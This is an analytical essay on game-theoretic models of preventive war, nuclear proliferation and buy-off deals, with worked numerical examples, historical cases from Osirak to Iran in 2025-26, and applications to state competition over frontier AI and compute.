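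In their reply to Spaniel, Debs and Monteiro pointed out that Blix's reports remained ambiguous until the invasion, and that he wrote his memoir in hindsight. They also argued that the United States might have attacked even if it had known that Iraq had no programme in March 2003, because it doubted that it would detect a future one. This defence makes the theory harder to refute, because if doubt about future detection is enough to explain an attack, hardly anything Iraq could have disclosed about its present activities would have counted against the theory.

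### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that an attack always succeeds. If it instead stops the investment with probability s, an investing state can gain even when its rival detects the work, and the condition for peace becomes (1 − ps)B ≤ k. With the example's costs, ps must be at least 0.8. Peace therefore requires perfect detection if attacks succeed 80 per cent of the time, and even perfect detection is not enough if they succeed 70 per cent of the time.

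Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor complex in June 1981 destroyed the reactor but lowered the chance of detecting what came next, whereas the model holds p constant after an attack. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Saddam responded by devoting more resources to the nuclear programme and hiding it better. He told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. By 1987 Iraq had a group dedicated to building a bomb, but Israeli intelligence did not begin to hear of the secret enrichment work until 1989. The attack also made the work harder, because doing without foreign suppliers closed off the plutonium route and large-scale centrifuge enrichment. Iraqi leaders had expected Israel to use force and had gone ahead anyway, which fits poorly with the claim that a credible threat deters a visible investment.

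The model may also make deterrence look harder than it is, because it assumes that the watching state never offers the investing state more than it would get from war. The investing state therefore loses only the wasted k if it is attacked. If the two states instead shared the benefits of peace equally, the investing state would lose a further 0.05 in an attack, and a detection probability of about 0.69 would be enough to deter it from investing. A leader who expects to lose power in the war has even more reason not to invest.

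In the model, only one state can invest. A watching state that could build the same capability might prefer to match its rival. If matching cost little and cancelled three quarters of the shift, B in the example would fall from 0.30 to 0.075, which is more than the cost of investing and less than the cost of war, so the rival would build and nobody would attack. But the model leaves out the fear of attack that each state would have if both were building. It also leaves out third parties, so an investing state never gains from leaving a neighbour unsure whether it has invested.

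The delay between investment and payoff gives the watching state time to act. If the capability took effect at once, an attack would come too late to prevent it, and the watching state would have to concede more. The delay therefore makes both deterrence and preventive war possible. Debs and Monteiro assume one period of delay and one chance to examine the evidence. In a programme that takes years, the watching state can postpone its decision and check again, but it risks waiting until an attack would be too late.

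## Programmes that advance in stages while a rival watches

Unlike Debs and Monteiro's model, the model in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) divides the weapons programme into stages and lets the watching state choose when to attack.

### Watching and waiting

The investing state has to complete an early stage and a last stage, such as enriching uranium and then building a working bomb. It tries to advance in each period, and its success depends partly on luck. A lucky state completes both stages in one period. The watching state knows that its rival starts in the early stage. In each later period, it either learns the rival's true stage or learns nothing. In any period, it can attack, which ends the programme permanently, or propose a division of the prize. If the rival completes the weapon, the watching state learns this immediately and has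 to concede more from then on.

Unless the two states make a deal, the investing state always tries to advance, because the programme costs it nothing and its rival has no reason to reward it for holding back. The rival knows that the investing state is trying to advance but doesn't know how far the programme has got.

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, a dissertation that contains an early version of the model written with Bas, gives the condition for attacking a rival that has visibly reached the last stage:

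λ(S − c) × δ/(1 − δ) > g

Here λ is the chance that the rival finishes within one period, S is how far the watching state's chance of winning would then fall, and c is how much the two states together lose per period from a war. As before, δ measures how much both states value the future. On the right, g is the most the watching state can gain this period by staying at peace.

Suppose the watching state would win a war now with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.5 once its rival has the weapon. The winner gets the prize in every period from then on, and war reduces each state's payoff by 0.1 per period. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 per period to the watching state and nothing to its rival. Until the weapon exists, the watching state can keep the whole prize, so it gains 0.2 from one more period of peace. If the rival finishes, the watching state keeps only 0.6 per period from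 then on, which is 0.2 less than if it had attacked in time. With δ at 0.9, losing 0.2 in every later period is equivalent to losing 1.8 today. The watching state therefore attacks if λ exceeds 0.2/1.8, or about 11 per cent. If λ is lower, it does not attack at any stage, because a programme in the early stage is even further from success.

Now let λ be 30 per cent, and let the chance of getting through the early stage be 20 per cent per period. The watching state attacks if it sees its rival in the last stage. If it sees the rival in the early stage, it waits, because the chance of the rival finishing within the period is only 6 per cent. If it learns nothing, it has to decide based on how likely the rival is to have reached the last stage. It should put that chance at 15 per cent after one period without news, 25 per cent after two and 32 per cent after three. The estimate levels off at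 58 per cent, because a rival that had been in the last stage for long would probably have finished. If the early stage were easier than the last, the estimate would climb towards 100 per cent instead.

The watching state may eventually attack without proof that its rival has left the early stage. In this example, if it learns the rival's stage in only 10 per cent of periods, it attacks after two periods without news, even though it still thinks the rival is probably in the early stage.

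### Surprise, crises and premature attacks

In this model, two identical rivalries can end differently depending on when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out. Coe matches several possible histories to real cases. The Soviet Union completed its bomb in 1949, sooner than a watching state in the model would have expected. In the 1990s, American suspicion of Iraq grew until war seemed close, and then inspectors found that Iraq's programmes were still rudimentary. That kind of crisis can recur, because suspicion falls to zero after each reassuring report and then grows again. Coe tentatively suggests that Egypt attacked Israel in the 1960s on suspicion alone, because it feared an Israeli bomb. This example is weak, since Israel struck first in 1967.

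Bas and Coe call an attack mistaken if the rival turns out to have been in the early stage. "Premature" describes the error better, because the target in their model is always arming, whereas the target of a mistaken attack in Debs and Monteiro's model is not. Without a deal, Bas and Coe's model therefore cannot produce a war like the one in 2003, when Iraq had no programme.

### Why delay and better surveillance can backfire

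Governments slow their rivals' programmes by blocking exports, sabotaging equipment and attacking the people working on them. According to an article from Georgia Tech, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national programmes. In the model, slowing a programme can make it more likely to succeed, because the watching state becomes more patient. The table applies the model to the example above, keeping the chance of finishing the last stage at 30 per cent per period.

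| Chance of passing the early stage | Chance of seeing the rival's stage | Periods without news before an attack | Weapon completed | War | Share of wars that are premature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1 | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 20% | 10% | 2 | 16% | 84% | 72% |
| 10% | 10% | no limit | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| 20% | 30% | 3 | 31% | 69% | 47% |
| 20% | 50% | 4 | 41% | 59% | 12% |
| 20% | 100% | does not arise | 30% | 70% | 0% |

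In the top three rows, the early stage becomes harder. When the chance of passing it falls from 30 to 10 per cent, silence alarms the watching state less, so it stops attacking without proof. The investing state then gets many more attempts, and its chance of eventual success rises from 10 to 81 per cent. Even allowing for the longer wait for the weapon, the programme is worth almost four times as much to the investing state.

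Delay can therefore encourage a state to start a programme. In Bas and Coe's model, the investing state can start for free. If starting instead cost half of one period's prize, the state would stay out when its chance of passing the early stage was 30 per cent, because the programme would be worth only 0.35 of that prize. At 20 per cent, the programme would be worth 0.54 of the prize, so the state would start.

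A small delay works as intended. If the chance of passing the early stage falls from 30 to 28 per cent, the watching state still attacks after one period without news, and completion becomes slightly less likely. The perverse effect appears only when the delay is large enough to change how long the watching state waits. In Bas and Coe's numerical simulations, large changes usually had this effect, but not always.

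Better surveillance catches more programmes in the last stage, but it also produces more reports that a rival is still in the early stage, and each of these gives the rival more time. The second effect is stronger when surveillance is poor and the watching state is impatient. In the table, raising the chance of seeing the rival's stage from 10 to 50 per cent makes a completed weapon two and a half times as likely. Beyond some point, further improvement makes completion less likely and war more likely, though these wars are no longer premature.

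Even perfect surveillance leaves a 30 per cent chance of a completed weapon, because the investing state may get lucky and pass through the last stage between observations. Certain detection brought peace in Debs and Monteiro's model because a state that was caught wasted what it had spent, whereas the investing state in Bas and Coe's model loses nothing by trying. Real programmes are expensive, which suggests that good surveillance deters more than the table implies.

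### Testing the model against intelligence estimates

If the model is right, states should attack, or seriously consider attacking, when they believe a rival is close to success. Bas and Coe tested this with American intelligence estimates compiled by Montgomery and Mount. They counted a programme as nearing success if the earliest date in the estimate's most likely range was at most four years away. For attacks, they used the data that Fuhrmann and Kreps collected for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), and added the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Israel's strike on Syria in 2007.

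Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises the results for 219 cases. In peacetime, the likelihood of an attack was about 6 per cent when success seemed near and 1.9 per cent when it seemed far off. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

The comparison of attack rates rests on only a few events, so the result for serious consideration carries more weight. But that result depends on judgements about what governments believed. Bas and Coe had estimates only from the United States and often used them in place of other potential attackers' estimates. They inferred, for example, that the Soviet Union expected South Africa to succeed soon after 1976, because Soviet intelligence had detected a test site. They assumed that Israel, the United States or both seriously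 considered attacking Iran in 2003 and 2005, although the records remain secret. They also left out the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because they judged them to be punishment. They report that dropping their most tentative additions does not change the results qualitatively.

Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are harder to fit to the model. Coe's early version used both as examples of a watching state that discovers a programme in its last stage and attacks at once. For the 2016 test, Bas and Coe placed both programmes in the early stage, because neither country had finished building a suitable reactor. On that coding, the best-known preventive strikes came well before the model predicts. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer sees this as the general pattern, with states attacking enemies they suspected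 of developing a nuclear option rather than enemies on the threshold of a weapon.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

States without nuclear weapons had suffered attacks on their nuclear facilities or materials more than a dozen times by the time of the survey by Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The attacks were aimed at four countries' programmes:

- **Germany.** British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942. Allied bombers hit it in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its equipment in 1944.
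- **Iraq.** Iran damaged the Osirak reactor slightly in 1980, and Israel destroyed it in 1981. The United States bombed many sites in the 1991 Gulf War and struck again in 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998.
- **Iran.** Iraq bombed the unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times between 1984 and 1988.
- **Syria.** Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in 2007, before it began operating.

Most of these attacks took place during wars that had other causes. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel.

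States seriously considered attacks much more often. In 1967 Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona. Indian leaders considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant several times in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid before calling it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States for help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s, but did not receive a positive response. In 1994 American officials were prepared to risk war with North Korea, until an agreement ended the crisis for a time.

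The two largest programmes, the Soviet and the Chinese, escaped attack. Some members of the American elite called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, when it already had the bomb. President Kennedy gave more serious thought to attacking the Chinese programme. His government's options included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan, but the United States held back, and China tested a weapon in 1964. According to Fuhrmann, officials feared the military consequences of an attack, as they later did with North Korea. This fits the model, in which the watching state tolerates a programme even in its last stage if c is high enough.

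Other evidence fits the model less well. In the model, nobody attacks a state once it has the weapon, but the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test. A state with a handful of bombs may still be unable to retaliate reliably, so its first test may not end the dangerous period.

Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute attacks on nuclear programmes to the threat a state perceives rather than to the programme's progress. In their statistical analysis of the years from 1941 to 2000, states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a programme if they had already fought its owner, if that owner was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. They found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation held states back. That finding is hard to reconcile with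 several cases in Fuhrmann's own survey. Indian officials feared condemnation, and President George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb al-Kibar because he expected a severe political reaction, although he thought the mission would be easy. The accounts may explain different parts of the decision. A history of conflict would help determine which programmes a state considers attacking, and progress or the expected consequences would influence when it considers an attack and whether it carries it out.

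### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States later joined the twelve-day campaign. Iran had the technical means to advance. It was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, not far short of the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and the day before the war it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). But American intelligence did not think that Iran's leaders had decided to use those means, and in March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

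The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026) and ended inspections of the bombed sites. By November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had neither returned to those sites nor inspected the Isfahan plant, whose exact location it had not verified. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that the accusation blamed the victim of the attacks for their effects (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

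The timing of the 2025 attack on Iran fits Bas and Coe's model in one sense, because Israel and the United States struck an advanced programme, unlike Iraq's in 1981 or Syria's in 2007. But Iran's programme had been advanced for a long time. Bas and Coe judged that between 2003 and early 2005 the United States and Israel had thought Iran was within four years of success. Braut-Hegghammer wrote in 2011 that Iran could already produce the material for a bomb but that its elite seemed not to agree on building one. If the ability to enrich uranium marks the last stage, the attack came many years late. The model could explain the delay if the expected cost of a war had fallen by 2025, but then the timing would be due to that fall and not to Iran's progress.

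Fuhrmann and Kreps's explanation fits somewhat better. In 2012 they thought an attack less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries then exchanged strikes in April and October 2024, so violent conflict came before the attack, as Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis would predict. But those strikes may also have changed how much harm Israel expected to suffer in a war, so we cannot tell from this case alone which explanation is right.

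Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that an attack would achieve much, because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild. The attacks in 2025 did more damage than one would expect from that argument, but the uninspected plant at Isfahan is the kind of problem they had in mind. Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence how much of the programme survives.

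The attack also failed to settle the matter, whereas an attack in the model does. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that it again involved strikes on nuclear facilities. Bas and Coe's reasoning suggests one way the first campaign could have made a second more likely. Without inspections, the watching state receives fewer reassuring reports and attacks sooner on suspicion. In the example, it waits four periods without news before attacking if it sees its rival's stage half the time, but only two if it sees the stage a tenth of the time. Showing that this happened in 2026 would take evidence of what the Israeli and American governments believed about the programme that February.

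### What makes success imminent

In the model, success is imminent when there is an unacceptably high chance that the programme will finish before the watching state's next opportunity to stop it. The acceptable chance depends on how much the weapon would change and how great the losses from a war would be, so imminence can't be defined as a fixed number of years. Imminence also depends on how quickly the watching state can act. Coe thinks the United States would need between a few months and a year to attack after an intelligence discovery. A state that could respond within a week could wait longer.

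The legal argument about Osirak was about a similar question. According to Braut-Hegghammer, defenders of the raid called it preemptive, and therefore lawful, while critics replied that a research reactor under international safeguards posed no acute risk. Later evidence showed that Iraq meant to learn from the reactor rather than use it to produce plutonium for a weapon.

Bas and Coe assume that an attack works equally well at any stage, but in practice it may work best early. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility when Israel struck, and that neither was on the verge of a weapon. If a programme becomes harder to destroy as it grows, the last good opportunity to attack comes before the last stage. That would explain why Israel struck early, and would still fit the idea that states wait as long as they safely can.

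For frontier AI, it is hard to say what the last stage would be. Outsiders can see a large data centre being built, but like an unfinished reactor, it shows only that its owner may later be able to do something more important. Training a very capable system is closer to the last stage, but outsiders can't easily tell one training run from another, and even the developer may not know what the system can do until it has tested it. After training, the developer can copy the system to other sites, so an attack on the original data centre would come too late to destroy the system. The last stage could instead be adoption by the armed forces. If Danzig is right that adoption matters most, this stage could last for years and have no clear end.

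The choice between these candidates changes what the model predicts. If the decisive step were short and hidden, a watching state could not be sure of seeing it. In the example, the watching state attacks at the outset if the chance of a rival completing both stages in one period exceeds 11 per cent. That threshold would be higher if war were more damaging, and war between nuclear-armed states could easily be damaging enough to rule out an attack at any stage. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test to show everyone that a programme has succeeded. If AI's military value instead grew a little with each new system, there would be no last stage for the watching state to wait for.

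## Power shifts built up from many small investments

States usually build conventional strength by adding troops, ships or railways year after year. *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) models such a build-up as a series of separate choices to arm. In this model, a long series of modest steps can lead to war even if both states see every step and neither has private information.

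### Appeasement, war or a grand bargain

Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. The investing state can take up to T steps, at most one per period. Each step costs it k, which it could have spent at home or against another rival. In this model, the watching state's chance of winning a war starts at p, and each step immediately lowers it by Δ. The watching state sees the step and then either attacks or proposes a division, which the investing state accepts or rejects by fighting. A war settles the dispute permanently. As before, c is the two states' combined loss per period from a war.

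The model has three main outcomes. In appeasement, the investing state arms at every opportunity, and each time the watching state concedes just enough to avoid war. In a grand bargain, the watching state concedes more than it has to, the investing state stops arming before the shift is complete, and the division then stays the same. The third outcome is war in the first period.

Suppose p is 0.6 and the investing state can take thirty steps, each costing 0.15 and shifting the odds by 2 percentage points. War costs each state 0.05 per period, and δ is 0.9. The table gives each state's payoff as an equivalent amount per period, after subtracting the cost of arming.

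| Outcome | Watching state | Investing state |
|---|---|---|
| War after the first step | 0.53 | 0.355 |
| Appeasement through all thirty steps | 0.50 | 0.355 |
| Grand bargain | 0.55 to 0.645 | 0.45 to 0.355 |

The watching state prefers war to appeasement here, even though each step is small. Both states can do better with a grand bargain from the first period. The investing state then never arms, so the two states avoid the costs of both arming and war.

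### Why a long series of steps can be worse than war

To keep the peace, the watching state has to leave its rival at least as well off as a war would. After a war, the investing state would have nothing left to arm for and could spend the money on something else. If peace continues, it will pay k again in the next period. The watching state therefore has to concede an extra δk in every period in which its rival still has a step to come. One such payment is cheaper than a war, but many together may not be. With the timing described above, the watching state prefers war when

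k(δ − δᵀ) > c

The left side is the cost of all the arming after the first step, expressed as an amount per period. It grows with T, so beyond a threshold length, war is an equilibrium and appeasement is not. In the example, the watching state would tolerate 13 steps but not 14.

The condition does not include the size of each step. Step size matters only because arming has to be worth its cost, which here requires a shift of more than 1.5 points per step. Powell's condition for war does depend on how far power shifts in one period, and a shift of 2 points is far too small to meet it.

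But a long build-up isn't enough to produce a war. The left side never exceeds δk, which is 0.135 in the example, however many steps remain. If the two states' combined losses from war would be greater than that per period, the watching state prefers appeasement to war even if the build-up never ends. The result also depends on war ending the arming. If the winner had to garrison its gains, or the loser could rearm, war would save less and the threshold would be higher.

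The threat of war also sustains a grand bargain. If the investing state takes the generous offer and arms anyway, the watching state expects many more steps of arming and prefers to fight. If the watching state cuts its offer, the investing state resumes arming, and war follows. In Chadefaux's model nobody can rearm before the next round, but here the investing state could arm in any period and chooses not to.

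War and a grand bargain of this kind are therefore possible under the same conditions, and the model does not predict which will happen. Frendem and colleagues think this helps explain why statistical studies find only a weak link between power shifts and war. Even a measure of how fast states should expect power to shift explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in conflict. The explanation is reasonable, but a theory that allows either war or a lasting settlement is hard to test by counting wars, so researchers have to look at which options governments took seriously.

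### Why the threat of attack does not stop the first step

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a fully visible investment never leads to war, because an attack would cancel it. In the model of repeated arming, however, each step has already changed the odds of winning a war by the time the watching state can respond. A state that takes one step and is then attacked has spent 0.15 to raise its chance of winning a war over all present and future prizes by 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 today, so it gains by arming even if it knows it will be attacked.

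The difference comes from the assumption that each step takes effect at once. If each step took one period to take effect, Debs and Monteiro's result would hold again wherever the threat to attack was credible. With immediate effects, the watching state must add a payment to its threat. The payment is small in the example, since the investing state could get 0.35 per period by fighting without having armed and will abstain from investing in exchange for 0.355.

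An immediate effect is not enough to cause a war, however. If the rival could take only one step, the watching state would have nothing left to prevent after that step and would concede. If more steps can follow, the watching state has a reason to fight, because a war after the first step prevents the rest.

### Slow shifts that nobody chooses

Krainin finds that slow but persistent shifts can cause war, after a delay, even when they are exogenous and cost nothing. An extension of Powell's inequality shows how this can happen. A rising state can always accept nothing for n periods and then fight when it is stronger. Peace until then is therefore worth at least δⁿM₁(t+n) to it, and the declining state can get no more than what is left. Peace cannot last that long if

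δⁿM₁(t+n) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where B is once more the value today of all the prizes. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and the rising state's chance of winning climbs by 2 points per period, from 30 to 90 per cent. With δ at 0.99, the left side is 29 per cent of B and the right side is 20 per cent. War must come at some point in those thirty periods, though not necessarily in the first.

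In this account, the rising state can't promise its rival a large enough share of future benefits to make up for its own growing strength. In the model of repeated arming, by contrast, the cost of arming makes peace expensive. The kind of war Krainin describes occurs only if states are patient. Frendem and colleagues limit how patient states can be in their model to ensure that any war in it has a different cause.

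The remedies also differ, because states cannot agree to stop a shift that neither of them controls. A grand bargain that prevents arming can still survive some uncontrolled growth. In the example, it can survive a total of 9.5 points of such growth, after which the two states would have to renegotiate.

### Britain and Russia in Asia, 1869 to 1907

Frendem and colleagues apply their theory to the rivalry between Britain and Russia, as Russia expanded through Central Asia and Britain feared for its hold on India. They identify four major British concessions, classing those of 1873, 1885 and 1895 as appeasement and the 1907 concession as a grand bargain.

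The 1885 crisis began when Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, on a disputed stretch of border. Britain had committed itself to defending Afghanistan, but it let Russia keep Panjdeh and then argued for months over how far a neighbouring district extended. The settlement did not limit Russian troops or railways, and Russia later made demands elsewhere.

Around 1900, British officials began to expect much faster change. A Russian railway had reached Tashkent in 1898, and Russia planned to extend it to the Afghan border. In 1902 Edward Grey, who later became foreign secretary, described three possible policies: resist Russia everywhere in Asia and risk war, settle all the Asian disputes together, or go on conceding them one at a time. He wanted a general settlement if Russia would agree, and called conceding the disputes one by one "intolerable". Others doubted that Russia would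 ever accept a limit. In October 1904 the Russian fleet, on its way to fight Japan, accidentally fired on British trawlers, and several cabinet members argued for war before Russia apologised and paid reparations.

The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 covered Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet, an area of about 3.5 million square kilometres. Russia promised not to build railways in the British sphere of influence or seek a port on the Indian Ocean. Russia later dropped its planned railway to the Afghan border.

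This sequence fits the theory in one respect. British leaders considered war and a comprehensive settlement at the same time, once both looked better than further small concessions. But Emerson argues in *The First Cold War* for a simpler explanation, that Britain and Russia settled because they realised they had more to fear from Germany than from each other. Frendem and colleagues reply that Germany rarely came up in the negotiations. They also treat the rise of a third power as a shock that makes both war and a grand bargain more attractive. Much of the evidence for Emerson's explanation therefore also fits their theory, so the case cannot distinguish between the two. Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 may also have made Russia more willing to settle.

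The case provides even less evidence about the model's mechanism. The British officials whom Frendem and colleagues quote worried about Russia's growing strength and the cost of Britain's own defences. Those worries fit Krainin's account at least as well as one in which Britain had to compensate Russia for the cost of arming. Railways are also built over years and in plain view, so they do not shift power at once. The agreement did not last long enough to test its durability, because the Soviet government repudiated the tsar's treaties in 1918. By then Russia had intervened against the constitutional revolution in Persia, which suggests the rivalry had not ended in 1907.

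### Compute as a series of steps or a single leap

Companies and governments add compute every year, so the spending comes in steps. The build-up would resemble the model of repeated arming only if each year's chips brought a modest gain in power soon after they began running, and both states expected many more such years. A data centre takes time to build, so a rival gets more warning than in the model, but the warning would matter little if the rival could not stop construction without a major war.

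A bigger difference is that AI investment can be profitable. In the model, k is what a state gives up to arm. If data centres pay for themselves, the investing state gives up nothing, its rival has nothing to compensate it for, and this route to war disappears. The model would then apply only to spending beyond what the market justifies, such as subsidised chip production or military systems. Growth that firms would pursue anyway is closer to the shifts that Krainin studies.

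The cost of war matters even more. Suppose a war between nuclear powers would cost them half of the disputed prize in every period. With δ at 0.9, a long build-up could lead to war only if each step cost the investing state more than 55 per cent of that prize. It is hard to imagine a yearly increment of compute costing that much. Fearon, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, argues that advanced AI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states, because the defender could use decoys, randomisation and other delivery systems. If that is right, the cost of war would stay high throughout the build-up. A limited strike would cost less, but unlike a war in the model, it would not end the build-up. The threat behind a grand bargain would be weak for the same reason, although Frendem and colleagues find that grand bargains can hold under limited conditions, even where appeasement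 is better than war.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that a state would attack a rival's AI projects, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to do it. In the model of repeated arming, a state watching its rival build up needs no such threshold. Its reason to fight is strongest at the start, when most of the steps are still to come, and weakens as the build-up nears its end. But the state has to know roughly how many steps remain, and nobody knows how many remain in a build-up of compute.

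Steady spending could also produce a sudden change in power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider that AI far beyond human ability might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, or might arrive in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. In an explosion, years of added compute might change the balance of power very little until one more addition changed it enormously.

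Patell and Guest model AI as a leap of this kind. The investing state signals that it will act with restraint, and its rival then decides whether to fight. The investing state gains a decisive advantage only after that decision, and then chooses whether to use it. Because the rival can act before power shifts, it could in principle deter a leap, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, if it recognised the attempt in time.

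Frendem and colleagues assume that both states know the size and number of the steps. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so rivals may disagree about how it affects the balance of power. A government might therefore mistake a rival's next small step for a large one.

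## Paying a rival not to build

A watching state that cannot credibly threaten an attack may still be able to reach a buy-off deal, in which it makes lasting concessions, such as aid, trade or a larger share of what the two states dispute, and in return the investing state does not build. Such a deal differs from deterrence, which needs no concessions, and from appeasement, which does not stop the rival from arming. A grand bargain over a long build-up is a buy-off deal that the states keep partly because they would otherwise fight.

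Spaniel found that such deals can last, even though the investing state could take the payments and still build, and the watching state could stop paying. The result surprised him. He recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* that he took up the subject in 2009, after watching President Obama urge Iran to accept concessions in return for ending its nuclear programme. He set out to show that power politics would doom the idea, because strong states have no reason to negotiate with weak ones.

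### Sharing what nobody spends on building

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models two states that bargain over an unlimited number of periods. In any period, the investing state can pay to build nuclear weapons, and the watching state can see it do so. The investing state does not build and gets no concessions if the watching state would attack in response or if the weapons would cost more than they are worth. The watching state makes concessions only when its rival would gain by building and attacking would do the watching state too much harm for the threat to be credible.

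Suppose the investing state gets 0.3 of the prize in each period now and would get 0.6 once it had built. Building costs 2, and both states value the next period at 0.9 of the present one. The extra 0.3 in every later period is worth 2.7 today. The state would not build if building cost more than 2.7, and its rival would attack to stop it if the two states' combined losses from war were below 2.7. Suppose those losses are above 2.7.

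Without a deal, the investing state builds. It gets 0.3 now and 0.6 in each later period, which is worth 3.7 after subtracting the cost, compared with 3.0 if it never builds. The watching state gets 4.3. Now suppose the watching state offers x in every period for as long as its rival abstains. The rival can still pocket this period's offer and build, which is worth x − 2 + 5.4. Abstaining is worth 10x, so the deal holds if x is at least 0.378. In general, the lowest offer that works is

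x = w₁ − k(1 − δ)/δ

where w₁ is what the investing state would get per period after building, k is the cost of building and δ is the value of the next period relative to this one.

At 0.378 per period, the investing state gets 3.78 in total and the watching state 6.22. Both do better than they would without a deal because nobody spends 2 on weapons. The watching state receives most of the saving because it makes the offers. It also has a reason to keep offering 0.378. If it cut the offer back to 0.3, its rival would take the deal to be over and build, leaving the watching state with 4.3.

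| Cost of building | Lowest offer that works | Watching state's total with a deal | Investing state's total with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

If building costs nothing, the price rises to the full 0.6 and there is no saving to share. The watching state would have to pay at once what its rival could otherwise demand only after building, so it prefers to keep 0.7 for one more period and get 4.3. It makes the same choice at any building cost below 0.27. A very low cost can therefore hurt the investing state too, as Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) points out. In the example, the investing state gets 5.67 if building costs 0.3, because its rival pays it to abstain, but only 5.5 if building costs 0.2, because its rival offers no deal and it builds.

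A state that gives up its programme saves only the money it has not yet spent. If it has already spent half of a total cost of 2, it can demand 0.49 per period instead of 0.38, so waiting makes a deal more expensive.

In Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel concludes that explaining proliferation requires explaining why bargaining failed. One of his explanations is that the threat of attack may become more credible over time. Suppose the watching state cannot attack now but could from the next period on. Once it could attack, it would have no reason to pay, and the investing state would be back at 0.3. For the investing state, waiting is worth x + 2.7 and building now is worth x + 3.4. No payment today can change its choice, because it would take the payment and build anyway. Spaniel applies this reasoning to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. The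 United States was too weary after the Second World War to threaten another war, but Soviet leaders could not expect that to last.

### Early deals, late deals and none in between

In Spaniel's model, the watching state pays only when it cannot credibly threaten war. Bas and Coe's *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) comes close to the opposite view, that two states can make a deal only if they would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. The models differ in what a deal saves. In the early version of their theory in Coe's dissertation, the programme is free, so a deal can leave both states better off only by avoiding a war. The threat of war alone also deters less in that version, because the watching state may not notice the work in time.

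Once the watching state knows that its rival has reached the last stage and would attack if they had no deal, Coe shows that a deal can hold if

λS ≤ c[λ + τ(1 − λ)]

As in the model of staged programmes, λ is the rival's chance of finishing within one period, S is the shift in the odds and c is the combined loss per period from a war. The new term, τ, is the chance per period that the watching state notices cheating. The left side is the expected gain from cheating. On the right, c is the most that the watching state would pay, and the rival loses this payment if the watching state notices the cheating or the finished weapon reveals it.

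The faster a rival's programme, the more monitoring a deal needs. In the earlier example, the weapon shifts the odds by 0.4 and a war costs 0.2 per period. If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of finishing in each period, the watching state needs a 25 per cent chance of noticing cheating. If the chance of finishing is 30 per cent, it needs a 43 per cent chance of noticing, and if the chance of finishing is above 50 per cent, no amount of monitoring is enough. If the chance of finishing is below 11 per cent, the watching state would not attack anyway, so it has no reason to pay the rival.

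Bas and Coe conclude that states are most likely to make a deal when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. Sanctions enforce the early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces the late one. Deals are rarer in between, perhaps because the programme is advanced enough to make cheating attractive but the other state isn't yet alarmed enough to attack.

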